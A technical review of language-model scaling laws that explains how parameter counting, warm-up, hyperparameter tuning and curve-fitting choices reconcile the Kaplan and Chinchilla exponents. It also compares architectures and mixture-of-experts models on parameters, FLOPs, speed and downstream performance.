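Kaplan and colleagues trained their models on a dataset of about 23 billion tokens from web pages linked on Reddit. The models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, excluding vocabulary embeddings. Nearly all runs used 250,000 steps of 524,288 tokens each. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, rose during a 3,000-step warm-up and then declined towards zero. For each amount of compute $C$, the researchers found the model size with the lowest loss. The best parameter count $N$ grew as $C^{0.73}$. Since $C = 6ND$, where $D$ is the number of training tokens, $D$ grew as $C^{0.27}$.

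Under the Kaplan law, a developer with ten times the compute should train a model 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much text, which cuts tokens per parameter by nearly two thirds. Developers followed this approach with GPT-3, Jurassic-1, Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG, which have between 175 and 530 billion parameters but were each trained on only 270 to 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models on 5 to 500 billion tokens. The models had 70 million to 16 billion parameters, this time counting the embeddings, and the learning-rate decay was matched to the length of each run. They estimated the exponent in three ways. Tracing the lowest loss across full training curves gave 0.50, and an IsoFLOP sweep over nine compute budgets gave 0.49. Fitting the formula $L = E + A/N^{\alpha} + B/D^{\beta}$ to all the runs gave 0.46.

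The Chinchilla researchers then tested the result at full scale. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about as much compute as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher. Its perplexity on WikiText-103, a larger relative of WikiText-2, was 7.16, compared with 7.75 for Gopher. The researchers caution that Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text, some of which may overlap with the test set, but it also did better on most question-answering and reasoning benchmarks. They also compared the two laws directly in a smaller test at 10²¹ FLOPs, where the optimal size is about 4.7 billion parameters under the 2020 law and about 2.9 billion under the 2022 law. They trained one model near each size, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss.

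The 2022 allocation works better for large models, and Hoffmann and colleagues suggested two reasons why the 2020 study reached a different one. The first was that the 2020 runs shared a learning-rate schedule planned for 131 billion tokens. A loss read off early in such a run comes from a model whose learning rate is still high, so it is worse than the loss of a run planned to end there. The second was that many of the 2020 models had fewer than 100 million parameters. The frontier of loss against compute curves slightly, so a straight line fitted to small models gives the wrong allocation for large ones.

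### The missing vocabulary weights

Kaplan and colleagues got cleaner trends by leaving embeddings out of the parameter count $N$, because models of different depths then fell on a single curve. But scaling laws use $N$ both to predict loss and to estimate training compute as $6ND$, and the count that gives the cleanest loss trend can still give a badly wrong compute estimate.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, worked out what this does to the exponent. The vocabulary weights grow in proportion to the width $d$. The layer weights grow as $d^2$ times the number of layers, or as $d^3$ if depth grows along with width. The vocabulary weights are therefore proportional to the cube root of the layer weights:

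$$N_{\text{total}} = N_{\text{layers}} + \omega\, N_{\text{layers}}^{1/3}$$

Fitting this formula to the model sizes in the Chinchilla study gave $\omega \approx 47{,}500$. The two terms are equal at about 10 million layer weights, and below that the vocabulary term is larger.

In a very small model, then, $N_{\text{total}}$ is roughly proportional to $N_{\text{layers}}^{1/3}$, and the size penalty $A/N_{\text{total}}^{\alpha}$ falls only as $N_{\text{layers}}^{-\alpha/3}$. Anyone who plots loss against layer weights sees a size exponent of $\alpha/3$ where the true one is $\alpha$. The best-size exponent changes with it:

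$$\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta} \quad\longrightarrow\quad \frac{\beta}{\alpha/3+\beta}$$

For small models, the adjustment raises the exponent relating optimal parameter count to training compute from 0.46 to 0.72 with the published Chinchilla constants, and from 0.51 to 0.76 with a later refit of the same formula. A law in which model size and data grow about equally with compute therefore looks like the Kaplan law at small scale.

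The exponent changes gradually from the smallest models to the largest, so the relation is not a true power law, although a straight line on logarithmic axes fits part of it well. Pearce and Song generated artificial training curves from the Chinchilla formula for 20 model sizes covering the 2020 study's range, and measured size and compute without embeddings. They fitted an exponent of 0.74 with the published constants and 0.78 with the refitted ones.

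They also trained five real models with 0.8 to 4.6 million total parameters. Counting all parameters gave an exponent of 0.49, and counting only the layers gave 0.74 for the same runs. These models are an extreme case because, with a vocabulary of 50,257, a model with 0.8 million total parameters can be at most about 16 numbers wide, so nearly all of its weights are in the embedding table.

They used the same runs to test the learning-rate explanation. With the best learning rate chosen for each model size, the exponent was 0.49 without learning-rate decay, 0.46 with one decay schedule per size, and 0.49 when they trained each size for six different lengths with a decay schedule for each length, much as the Chinchilla study did. Using a single learning rate for all sizes changed the exponent more, to 0.58.

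The difference in how parameters were counted also accounts for much of the disagreement over how fast the loss falls with compute. The Chinchilla formula implies that the reducible loss falls as $C^{-0.16}$ or $C^{-0.18}$, depending on the constants. Pearce and Song fitted a pure power law, with no irreducible loss, to their artificial small-model data and got an exponent of 0.066 to 0.069, not far from the 2020 study's 0.05.

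### What each correction did

Porian and colleagues reproduced the 2020 setup with more than 900 training runs at similar amounts of compute, then corrected it step by step. Before the corrections, their exponent was about 0.85. Kaplan's team had originally measured 0.88, then lowered it to 0.73 with a formula that adjusts for batch size, the number of tokens in each step.

The first correction was to count the output layer. The study's smallest model has only about 0.33 million weights without it, so by the 2020 count the lowest budget of 1.25 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs is enough to train this model on about 6 billion tokens. That run would really take about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, 16 times as much. For the largest model, the error is less than 10%. Omitting the output layer understates size and compute by the same factor, which moves a point down and left by equal distances on a log-log plot of size against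 compute. Only the small models move far, so the fitted line tilts towards a slope of 1.

The warm-up has a similar effect. It lasted 3,000 steps for every model, or about 1.6 billion tokens. For small models, the best amount of data was often smaller, so training would have ended before the learning rate reached its full value. These models had to train past the warm-up to reach a decent loss, which set a minimum amount of data. If data can't shrink with the compute budget, only model size can, and the exponent again moves towards 1. Porian and colleagues shortened the warm-up to as many tokens as the model has parameters.

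The last correction was to tune the batch size, learning rate and one optimizer setting. With 524,288 tokens per step, the best small runs lasted only a few hundred steps, which is probably too few. The researchers searched for the best values on models of up to 108 million parameters, then used the trends to choose values for larger models.

| Setup | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Exponent, RefinedWeb | Best tokens per parameter, RefinedWeb |
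|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the 2020 study | 0.86 | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Output layer counted | 0.70 | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorter warm-up as well | 0.60 | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Learning-rate decline matched to each run as well | 0.57 | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Settings tuned for each size, constant learning rate | 0.52 | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

The last column gives the range of best token-to-parameter ratios across the compute budgets. Under the 2020 conventions, the ratio varies almost two-hundredfold. After the corrections, it is nearly constant, so the best model size and amount of training data grow at nearly the same rate.

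Matching the learning-rate decline to each run changed the exponent by only 0.03, and the final setup reached 0.50 without any decline. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) nevertheless repeats the explanation based on training schedules, attributing the 2020 result to extrapolation from early, unconverged training. But the final setup in the table also takes its losses from runs stopped well short of convergence.

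The effects of the corrections are roughly additive. Tuning lowered the exponent by about 0.1 when it came after the other corrections. When Porian and colleagues applied the tuned settings but kept the original count and warm-up, the exponent fell by a similar amount to 0.72, close to the 2020 study's adjusted 0.73. The output layer and the warm-up together account for the remaining distance to 0.50. Pearce and Song attribute most of that distance to counting alone. They judge the differing warm-ups to be a minor factor, but they ran no experiment on them. The step-by-step reproduction by Porian and colleagues is better evidence on the warm-up, because it changed the warm-up in real training runs and used about a thousand times as much compute.

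All three problems shrink as models grow. The output layer becomes a tiny part of the total, a fixed warm-up takes up a smaller share of training, and the loss gets less sensitive to tuning. A steep slope measured among small models is therefore weak evidence about the slope among large ones.

### One set of runs, three exponents

*Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (Saunders, Ren and He, 2026) gives the cleanest demonstration of the counting effect. Its networks use on-or-off spikes as internal signals and have higher losses than Transformers trained with the same compute. They build on RWKV, a recurrent design without attention, so the $6ND$ rule needs no attention correction. Saunders, Ren and He trained 19 combinations of model size and compute budget, using four budgets between 3 × 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOPs. They then fitted the best-size exponent three times, changing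 only what they counted as a parameter.

With $l$ layers of width $d$ and a vocabulary of $v$ = 50,277 tokens, the layers have $13ld^2$ weights. The input table and the output layer have $vd$ weights each. The fraction of all parameters that belongs to the vocabulary is therefore

$$\frac{2vd}{13ld^2 + 2vd} = \frac{2v}{13ld + 2v}$$

The vocabulary contributes a fixed amount of about 100,000 to the numerator, while $13ld$ grows with both depth and width. In the smallest model, with 10 layers of width 384, $13ld$ is about 50,000, so the vocabulary accounts for 67% of the 57.8 million parameters. In the largest, with 29 layers of width 1,536, $13ld$ is about 579,000 and the vocabulary's share is 15%. The same formula would give a share of about 1% for Chinchilla, which has 80 layers of width 8,192.

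The apparent size gap between small and large models therefore depends on which parameters are counted. From the smallest model to the largest, the layer weights grow 46-fold but the total parameter count grows only 18-fold. The next table shows how this affects the best model size at the lowest and highest budgets. The first two rows of sizes follow from the paper's token-to-parameter ratios, and the total counts come directly from the paper.

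| What counts as a parameter | Best size at 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs | Best size at 10¹⁹ FLOPs | Growth | Fitted exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers only | about 45 million | about 595 million | 13-fold | 0.748 |
| Layers and output layer | about 74 million | about 640 million | 8.6-fold | 0.624 |
| All weights | 101 million | 693 million | 6.9-fold | 0.556 |

The three counts differ by a factor of more than two at the lowest budget and by about 16% at the highest, even though the training runs and losses are identical. All three lines fit equally well, with an $R^2$ of about 0.996, so we can't use the quality of the fit to choose between the counts.

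The compute budgets use the middle parameter count, which matches the arithmetic the models perform. The researchers still prefer the total count as a measure of model size, following Pearce and Song, who argue that embeddings store real knowledge about words. At the lowest budget, the best model has 101 million parameters by the total count, which implies about 0.49 billion training tokens. But the middle count set the length of the runs, so the model processed about 0.68 billion. The middle count is smaller because it leaves out the input table, which adds parameters but almost no computation.

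Saunders and colleagues conclude that their departure from 0.50 is largely due to how parameters are counted. This convincingly explains the drop from 0.748 to 0.556, but a gap remains. Porian and colleagues, who also count the output layer and exclude the input table, reached about 0.50 after tuning, while the spiking models gave 0.624 under that convention. Dropping any one of the four budgets still gives a value between 0.605 and 0.674. The architecture might explain the rest, as might the fixed batch of 16 sequences, since only the learning rate varied with model size.

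Four budgets are also few for estimating a slope. With total parameters, the exponent was 0.454 from two budgets, 0.537 from three and 0.556 from four. Rerunning the best configurations with other random seeds changed the exponent by less than 0.01, so the range of budgets caused much more uncertainty than noise between runs did.

### Parabolas and other fits

Even researchers who agree on what to count can get different exponents from the same runs, because they fit different curves. The most common method, which the spiking study used, is to fit a parabola to each U-shaped curve of an IsoFLOP sweep, with model size on a logarithmic scale, and take its lowest point as the best size. The researcher then draws a straight line through the best sizes on logarithmic axes. The line's slope is the exponent, and its intercept sets the actual recommended size.

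Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, tested this method on noise-free losses generated from the Chinchilla formula, so they knew the right answer. The parabolas recovered the exponent exactly but got the intercept wrong.

Fitting a parabola misplaces the minimum because a parabola is symmetric and the U-shaped loss curve usually isn't. The curve's left arm falls at a rate set by $\alpha$, and its right arm rises at a rate set by $\beta$. If $\alpha$ is larger, the left arm is steeper, and the parabola's minimum is at too large a model. The error is the same percentage at every compute budget, so on log-log axes it shifts the line of best model size against compute up or down without changing its slope.

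The shift is larger when the sweep covers a wider range of model sizes. With the published Chinchilla exponents, a sweep from one sixteenth to sixteen times the best size underestimated the best number of tokens by about 5%, while a sweep from half to twice the best size was off by 0.3%. When $\alpha$ was three times $\beta$, the widest sweep underestimated the number by 23%.

Badly centred sweeps can also bias the exponent. Researchers have to guess the best model size before they train anything, and they centre each sweep on that guess. If every guess is off by the same factor, only the intercept is wrong, but if the error grows with compute, the slope is wrong too. Czech and colleagues see signs of such drift in published sweeps from the Chinchilla, Llama 3 and DeepSeek papers.

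The range of sizes in the spiking models' sweeps also drifts relative to the best size. The middle of the range is about 10% above the best size at the lowest budget and little more than half of it at the highest. This drift is smaller than the threefold drift that Czech and colleagues simulated, and it probably matters less than having only four budgets.

#### The cost at Llama 3 scale

To estimate what this costs in practice, Czech and colleagues digitized the published sweeps for Meta's Llama 3 and extrapolated to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, the compute used for its 405-billion-parameter version. The parabola method led to about 60% more tokens, and therefore a smaller model, than fitting the whole formula directly. If the direct fit is right, the parabola method wastes 6.5% of the compute, because a better split between model size and tokens would reach the same loss with 6.5% less. They estimate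 this waste at $1.4 million, with a 90% interval from about $0.4 million to $2.9 million. The waste is small relative to the 60% difference in tokens because, at a fixed compute budget, the loss curve is nearly flat around its lowest point.

The 6.5% waste estimate has two weaknesses. It assumes that one fitted curve is correct and compares another with it, far beyond the range of the data. Also, when the researchers simulated sweeps from a Llama 3 formula, with the centres drifting threefold, the waste was only 0.2%, so most of the 6.5% must come from peculiarities of the real sweeps. After they removed points far from the centre and sweeps with hardly any curvature, the two methods nearly agreed.

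The remedy is to fit the whole formula using a technique called variable projection. Searching for all five constants at once is difficult because the loss barely changes when $A$ or $B$ moves a little, but changes sharply with $\alpha$ and $\beta$. For any fixed $\alpha$ and $\beta$, however, the formula is linear in $E$, $A$ and $B$, so ordinary least squares finds their best values directly. The program therefore only has to search over $\alpha$ and $\beta$. It tries a grid of 32 × 32 pairs and refines the best one.

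In tests with added noise, an uneven formula and drifting centres, the worst error in the size exponent was 716% with parabolas and 34% with variable projection. A careful version of the five-constant search did almost as well, at 44%. The tests assume that the Chinchilla formula is correct, so they can't show whether it holds for real models. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) keeps the IsoFLOP method but replaces the parabola with the U-shaped curve's own mathematical form, and finds that the best model size grows as $C^{0.52}$.

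#### Refitting Chinchilla

Direct fitting can also fail, as it did in the Chinchilla paper. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed about 240 of the Chinchilla paper's runs from the positions and colours of points in a published chart. Refitting the same formula to these runs gave an exponent of 0.513, compared with the 0.46 originally reported. At Chinchilla's scale, the optimum is about 70 tokens per parameter under the original fit and about 20 under the refit, which is the ratio used to train Chinchilla. With the refitted constants, the best model for Gopher's compute budget has about 72 billion parameters, close to Chinchilla's 70 billion.

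The main cause was that the fitting program minimized the average error over the runs instead of the sum, which made the numbers so small that the program stopped too early. One of the Chinchilla paper's lead authors confirmed this. The early stop also explains why the paper gave such a narrow interval for the exponent, 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs, and the paper had fewer than 500. Rounding added a separate error. The paper printed $\beta$ as 0.28 when the fitted value was 0.2849, which inflates the data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

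Others have since refitted the same Chinchilla runs. Czech and colleagues used 217 of them, all below 10²¹ FLOPs. McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, who built the *Gemstones* suite of open models for studying scaling laws, fitted only the runs that matched five of their own models.

| Fit of the formula to Chinchilla runs | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Original fit, stopped too early | 0.454 |
| 240 reconstructed runs | 0.513 |
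| 217 runs below 10²¹ FLOPs, errors measured on the logarithm of the loss | 0.557 |
| The same 217 runs, errors measured on the loss itself | 0.567 |
| Runs matching five Gemstones models | 0.612 |

Every row counts all parameters and uses the same formula, so the differences come only from the fitting and the choice of runs.

McLeish and colleagues trained the 22 Gemstones models, which range from 50 million to 2 billion parameters and from wide and shallow to narrow and deep, and saved more than 4,000 checkpoints. Counting all parameters, they got an exponent of 0.46 by tracing the lowest loss across the training curves and 0.70 by fitting the formula. Using only checkpoints beyond 120 billion tokens raised the first exponent to 0.80. Excluding the early checkpoints probably acts like the long warm-up in the 2020 study, because it sets a minimum amount of training data and leaves only model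 size to vary with the compute budget.

Exponents from two papers are therefore comparable only if both counted parameters the same way and fitted their curves the same way. The spiking models' exponent of 0.748, which counts only parameters in the layers, should be compared with the 2020 study's 0.73, and their total-parameter exponent of 0.556 with the 0.49 from Chinchilla's IsoFLOP sweep.

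## Ten architectures on which parameters, FLOPs and speed disagree

The Kaplan and Chinchilla studies compared Transformers with other Transformers. Within one architecture, a model with more parameters also takes more FLOPs and more time, so the choice of measure matters mainly for the smallest models. Between architectures, the three measures can disagree by a factor of ten or more. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) was an early and broad test of this. It covers more than 100 models with 15 million to 40 billion parameters, from ten architectures by its own count, although its main table lists twelve families.

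Every model had an encoder, which reads the whole input at once, and a decoder, which writes the output one token at a time. Each model trained to restore short spans of text removed from web pages. Tay and colleagues explain in the 2023 version that they chose this setup because some of the architectures can't generate text from left to right. Each model trained for 524,288 steps on the same corpus, with the same tokenizer, optimizer and learning-rate schedule, and then for another 100,000 steps on a mixture of language-understanding tasks.

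The next table lists eight of the models. FLOPs are in trillions for one forward pass. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so ranking them by FLOPs also ranks them by total training compute. Speed is in training steps per second on 16 of Google's TPU chips. The losses are for filling in missing text, so they aren't comparable with the left-to-right prediction losses in earlier sections.

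| Model | Parameters | FLOPs (trillions) | Steps per second | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer Small | 60M | 3.70 | 22.7 | 2.02 |
| Switch Tiny | 174M | 3.25 | 29.7 | 2.01 |
| ALBERT Small | 15M | 3.57 | 42.0 | 2.36 |
| Performer Small | 61M | 3.50 | 39.0 | 2.44 |
| LConv Small | 67M | 3.80 | 12.8 | 2.10 |
| Transformer Large | 738M | 34.3 | 3.6 | 1.61 |
| ALBERT Large | 34M | 31.6 | 5.1 | 2.20 |
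| Universal Large | 283M | 27.6 | 1.6 | 1.67 |

Across the first five models, FLOPs vary by only 17%, while parameter counts vary by a factor of almost 12 and speeds by a factor of 3.3.

### Why the three costs come apart

Switch Transformers are mixture-of-experts models that store 32 versions, called experts, of some feed-forward blocks and use one per token. Switch Tiny's parameter count is consistent with four layers of experts, which together hold 134 million weights, and each token uses about 4 million of these. As a result, Switch Tiny matches Transformer Small's loss with slightly fewer FLOPs but nearly three times the parameters.

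ALBERT applies one stored layer at every depth. ALBERT Large has about a twentieth of Transformer Large's parameters but uses 92% as many FLOPs, and its loss is 0.59 nats higher.

How good weight sharing looks depends on whether models are compared by parameters or by FLOPs. ALBERT Small has a lower loss than Transformer Tiny (2.36 against 2.47) with about the same number of parameters (15 and 16 million). But it uses three times the FLOPs, and its loss is 0.34 nats higher than that of Transformer Small, which uses the same FLOPs. Sharing also saves less training memory than the parameter count suggests. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) points out that the backward pass needs the intermediate results of every layer, whether or not the layers share weights.

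LConv replaces attention with lightweight convolutions, which slide a separate short filter along each channel of the token vectors. LConv Small takes about as many FLOPs as Transformer Small but runs at a little over half the speed. Dehghani and colleagues note that GPUs are more efficient at one large matrix multiplication than at several small ones. A FLOP count also leaves out the time spent fetching numbers from memory, which is often the bottleneck.

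The LConv Small speed may be a misprint, though, because the table also lists 12.8 steps per second for LConv Base, which has three times the parameters. Universal Large is more reliable evidence. It reuses its layers, somewhat like ALBERT, and runs at less than half the speed of Transformer Large despite using 20% fewer FLOPs.

A deep model can be slower than a wide one with similar parameters and FLOPs, because each layer has to wait for the previous one to finish, while the work inside a wide layer can run in parallel. Dehghani and colleagues compared two such image models, one with 48 layers and one with wider layers. The deep model looked clearly better on accuracy per FLOP, but not necessarily on accuracy per millisecond.

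*FLOPs vs Real Work* (2026), a replication study, timed convolutional layers with identical FLOPs but different configurations and found that they did not always take the same time. Efficiency could also vary greatly between one layer size and the next. The study tried to reproduce an earlier formula that corrects FLOPs to predict running time, but could not get accurate estimates.

### Rankings that change with size

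Tay and colleagues warn against judging an architecture at a single size, which was common practice. At the Tiny size, for example, LConv's loss was only 0.03 nats above the Transformer's, a gap that a different random seed might close. The gap grew to 0.08 at Small, 0.20 at Base and 0.26 at XL.

The Performer also scaled badly. It approximates attention so that the computation grows linearly with text length instead of quadratically. From Base to Large, both the Performer and the Transformer grew from about 224 to 739 million parameters, but the Performer's loss fell by 2.7%, compared with 8.4% for the Transformer. The Performer used only about 5% fewer FLOPs than the Transformer at either size.

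The ranking of some architectures changed with model size. The Evolved Transformer, a mix of convolutions and attention found by automated search, had a lower loss than the plain Transformer at the smallest size (2.45 against 2.47) and a higher loss at the largest (1.55 against 1.49). Its lead at the smallest size is weak evidence, because Evolved Tiny also used 8% more FLOPs. At the rate the Transformer's loss fell between Tiny and Small, 8% more FLOPs would lower it by about 0.03 nats, which is more than the 0.02 lead.

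The ranking reverses more clearly between LConv and the MLP-Mixer, which combines information across positions with fixed learned weights. LConv's loss was 0.05 nats lower at Small, where the two models' FLOPs were within 1% of each other, but the Mixer's was 0.14 nats lower at XL.

#### Slopes

Tay and colleagues fitted a straight line to each family's results to summarize how well it scales. Fitting loss against the base-10 logarithm of FLOPs for the five listed Transformer sizes reproduces their published slope of 0.54, so the slope is how much the loss falls, in nats, when FLOPs increase tenfold. The Transformer has the highest of these slopes, followed by the Universal Transformer at 0.50 and the GLU-Transformer, which has gated feed-forward blocks, at 0.49. The Performer has a slope of 0.25 and ALBERT 0.08. Tay and colleagues conclude that the plain Transformer scales best.

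That conclusion is less secure than it looks, partly because one entry in the FLOPs column is probably wrong. Transformer XL has the same depth and width as Transformer Large, but its feed-forward and attention matrices are four times as large, so it should take nearly four times the FLOPs. The table gives it 63.8 trillion, only 1.9 times as many. It lists 112 trillion for the XL version of the MoS-Transformer, a variant that averages several output distributions and needs about the same FLOPs as the Transformer at the other sizes. Using 112 trillion for Transformer XL lowers the Transformer's slope from 0.54 to 0.48, which nearly matches the 0.46 calculated from the listed MoS-Transformer rows.

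The other reason is that a slope measures improvement, and a family that starts with a high loss has more room to improve. The MoS-Transformer has a lower slope than the plain Transformer, but its loss was 0.04 to 0.10 nats lower at all five sizes, though it has somewhat more parameters at most of them.

#### One recipe for all

Training every model for the same number of steps made the study manageable but also affected the results. Transformer Tiny and Transformer XL were trained on the same text, so Tiny had about 180 times as many tokens per parameter. Given the Chinchilla results, both are unlikely to have been well trained for their compute budgets. The design also ignores differences in compute per token. The Funnel Transformer shortens the sequence as it passes through the encoder, and its Base model uses 29% fewer FLOPs than Transformer Base. With equal training compute, it could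 have been trained on 41% more text, which might have closed some of the 0.08-nat gap.

Tay and colleagues argue that the amount of pretraining text should matter less in their study than in Chinchilla's, because they then fine-tuned every model until it converged. That is a reasonable defence of the fine-tuned scores, but not of the pretraining losses.

The researchers also concede that other settings might have made some of the failing architectures work at larger sizes. ALBERT is one candidate, because their version shares weights between encoder and decoder as well as between layers. The largest Switch model is another. It has 29.6 billion parameters but a higher loss than the 3.9-billion version (1.62 against 1.56), which the researchers attribute in a footnote to the way they enlarged it. A poor result may therefore reflect the architecture, the settings or both, and the study can't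 separate them.

### What a lower loss buys

Test loss is convenient because it is smooth and takes little compute to measure, but people want models that perform tasks well. Tay and colleagues found that a good pretraining loss did not reliably lead to good task performance after fine-tuning. The next table shows five of their models with losses of 1.61 or 1.62. GLUE and SuperGLUE are collections of language-understanding tasks, and SQuAD tests question answering about a passage.

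| Model | Parameters | Test loss | GLUE | SuperGLUE | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer Large | 738M | 1.61 | 86.4 | 78.3 | 88.6 |
| Evolved Large | 1.0B | 1.62 | 86.2 | 77.1 | 88.0 |
| Switch XL | 29.6B | 1.62 | 84.0 | 75.2 | 87.5 |
| Funnel XL | 2.9B | 1.61 | 79.8 | 68.0 | 83.7 |
| MLP-Mixer XL | 2.86B | 1.61 | 57.3 | 58.9 | 65.7 |

Differences of a few points on SuperGLUE mean little here. The GLU and MoS Transformers are both minor variations on the Transformer and have the same loss at the Large size, 1.56, but their SuperGLUE scores differ by 5.4 points. The 19-point gap between Transformer Large and MLP-Mixer XL is too big to dismiss as this kind of variation.

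Tay and colleagues suggest a cause. SuperGLUE tasks usually require the encoder to compare two parts of the input, such as a question and a passage. Attention can match words anywhere in the text, but a convolution covers only a short stretch, and the Mixer combines positions with the same weights whatever words are there. Filling short gaps in web text probably requires less long-range matching, so convolutional models and the Mixer can do well in pretraining but poorly on SuperGLUE.

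Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints, saved copies of models at various points in training, and plotted each model's loss on ordinary held-out text against its loss on downstream tasks. The points from one training setup fall on a smooth curve,

$$L_{\text{task}} \approx K\,(L_{\text{text}} - E_{\text{text}})^{\kappa} + E_{\text{task}}$$

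where the two $E$ terms are the irreducible losses on text and on the task, and $K$ and $\kappa$ come from the fit. The researchers then changed one ingredient at a time and checked whether the new models fell on the old curve or a different one.

Changing the pretraining data moved the curve relating loss to task performance a lot. Changing the architecture from Llama, a Transformer, to Mamba, which replaces attention with a running summary of the text, moved it only slightly, as did changing the tokenizer. Model size, context length and optimizer settings made almost no difference. Two models trained on the same data to the same loss should therefore do about equally well on the tasks, whatever their design.

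The individual comparisons are close. After about 8 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a set of educational web pages, a 417-million-parameter Llama and a 421-million-parameter Mamba both had a loss of 2.90 on that kind of text. Llama's average task loss was 4.04 and Mamba's was 3.88. When the same Llama was trained on the Pile instead, a mixed collection of text, its average task loss was 4.68, so the data made four times as much difference as the architecture. Some tasks showed larger gaps between the architectures. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, Mamba's loss was 0.46 nats lower.

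Both studies held the pretraining data fixed when they compared architectures, so the data can't explain why they disagree. Three other differences might.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared only designs that read text from left to right and can pass information flexibly over long distances, while Tay's group included some that can't. The two studies agree fairly well where they overlap, since the Evolved, GLU and MoS variants mostly score close to a Transformer with the same loss. Mayilvahanan and colleagues argue that other architectures would be unlikely to change their conclusion, but the Mixer and convolution results are a reason to doubt that.

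The outcome measures also differ. The 2022 study measured accuracy after fine-tuning, while the 2025 study measured task loss, a model's loss on the correct answer, without fine-tuning. Task loss reflects capability only in a narrow sense. On ARC-Challenge, the harder set of science questions, one of the Mamba families never rose above chance accuracy, even though its task loss followed the curve.

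Finally, the models in the 2025 study learned to predict the next token, which resembles the downstream tasks more than filling gaps does. To separate these explanations, a study would need to train Mixers or convolutional models from left to right and score them in both ways.

The link between loss and accuracy is better supported within one architecture. For *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained 255 Transformers with 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOPs each and fitted a curve from loss to accuracy on MMLU, an exam-style benchmark. The curve also predicted the accuracy of OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 3, three Transformer families from outside the study.

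An average loss can still hide changes in the gap between subjects. For the models trained on one web corpus, the loss fell from 2.45 to 1.56 on science and engineering questions and from 3.16 to 1.61 on humanities questions over that range of compute, so the gap shrank from 0.71 to 0.05. A large gap between subjects in a small model may therefore not persist with more training compute.

### Experts against dense models at equal resources

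Switch Small has about twice the parameters of Transformer Base (460 million against 223 million) but a higher loss (1.85 against 1.75). Dehghani and colleagues argue that matching sparse models to dense ones on parameters is unfair, because sparse models are designed to do little arithmetic with many parameters. But matching on compute can also be unfair. They give the example of Perceiver IO, which has 425 million parameters. Its designers matched the FLOPs by shrinking the Transformer baseline to 20 million parameters and 6 layers, so the baseline was bound to do badly.

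Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, compared the two designs with both costs fixed. They trained more than 280 models with up to 5 billion total parameters. Their analysis separates total parameters, which take up memory, from active parameters $N_{\text{act}}$, the ones a single token uses. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) makes the same distinction and defines sparsity as the fraction of experts that are idle, which is 97% for a model that uses one expert out of 32. The training compute is $6N_{\text{act}}D$, so a sparse model can afford more text than a dense model with the same total. The fitted law is

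$$L = E + \frac{A_k}{N_{\text{act}}^{\alpha_k}} + \frac{B_k}{D^{\beta_k}}$$

where $k$ is an adjusted count of the experts. This is the Chinchilla formula with constants that depend on $k$. $A_k$ and $B_k$ are proportional to powers of $k$, and the exponents $\alpha_k$ and $\beta_k$ each change by a fixed amount whenever $k$ doubles.

Under the law, the best model has fewer active parameters and trains on more text as the number of experts grows. With 10²⁰ FLOPs, the best dense model has 1.7 billion parameters and trains on 9.7 billion tokens, while the best model with 32 experts has 669 million active parameters and trains on 24.9 billion tokens.

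To test the law when memory is also limited, the researchers trained models with 1.1 billion total parameters and equal compute. The models with two and four experts used 36% and 61% fewer FLOPs per token than the dense model, so they could train on about 1.6 and 2.6 times as much text. Both reached a lower loss than the dense model, even when the dense model had trained well past its optimal amount of data.

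At equal parameters, the dense model is better when both models train on the same text, as in Tay's study, but the mixture of experts is better at this size when both use the same compute. That advantage disappears when the training compute is very large for the available memory. Under the law, the best model for a 24-gigabyte graphics card has 16 experts when trained with 10²¹ FLOPs, has 4 with 10²², and is dense with 10²³. By then, memory limits the model's size and the training text is already plentiful, so it is better to use every stored weight on every token.

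The researchers also tuned the learning rate for each number of experts, and found that the best peak rate falls as experts are added. Their formula gives a model with 32 experts a peak rate 2.4 times lower than that of a dense model with the same active parameters. The 2022 comparison used one learning-rate schedule for every model, which could by itself explain some of the difference between Switch and ordinary Transformers.

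Researchers don't yet agree on how experts enter a scaling law. In the formula above, the number of experts changes the exponents, so the compute-equivalent gain of a mixture of experts over a dense model grows or shrinks with scale. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) describes conditions under which adding experts mainly changes the constants, so the gain would vary much less with scale. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) argues that several design choices, such as the number of active experts and the share of experts that all tokens use, affect the loss jointly and not always in one direction. If so, a law that describes the experts with a single number is incomplete.

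Loss may not be enough to compare models either. Ludziejewski and colleagues report that *Parameters vs FLOPs* found a different relationship between pretraining loss and performance on some downstream tasks for sparse and dense models. They also caution that their own results are based on FLOPs, which may not match training time on real hardware.

### Laws that include the cost of use

A model that many people use can take more compute to run than it took to train. Generating or reading a token needs only a forward pass, about two FLOPs per active parameter. Ludziejewski and colleagues therefore also fix a joint budget for training and use,

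$$6N_{\text{act}}D + 2N_{\text{act}}D_{\text{inf}} = F$$

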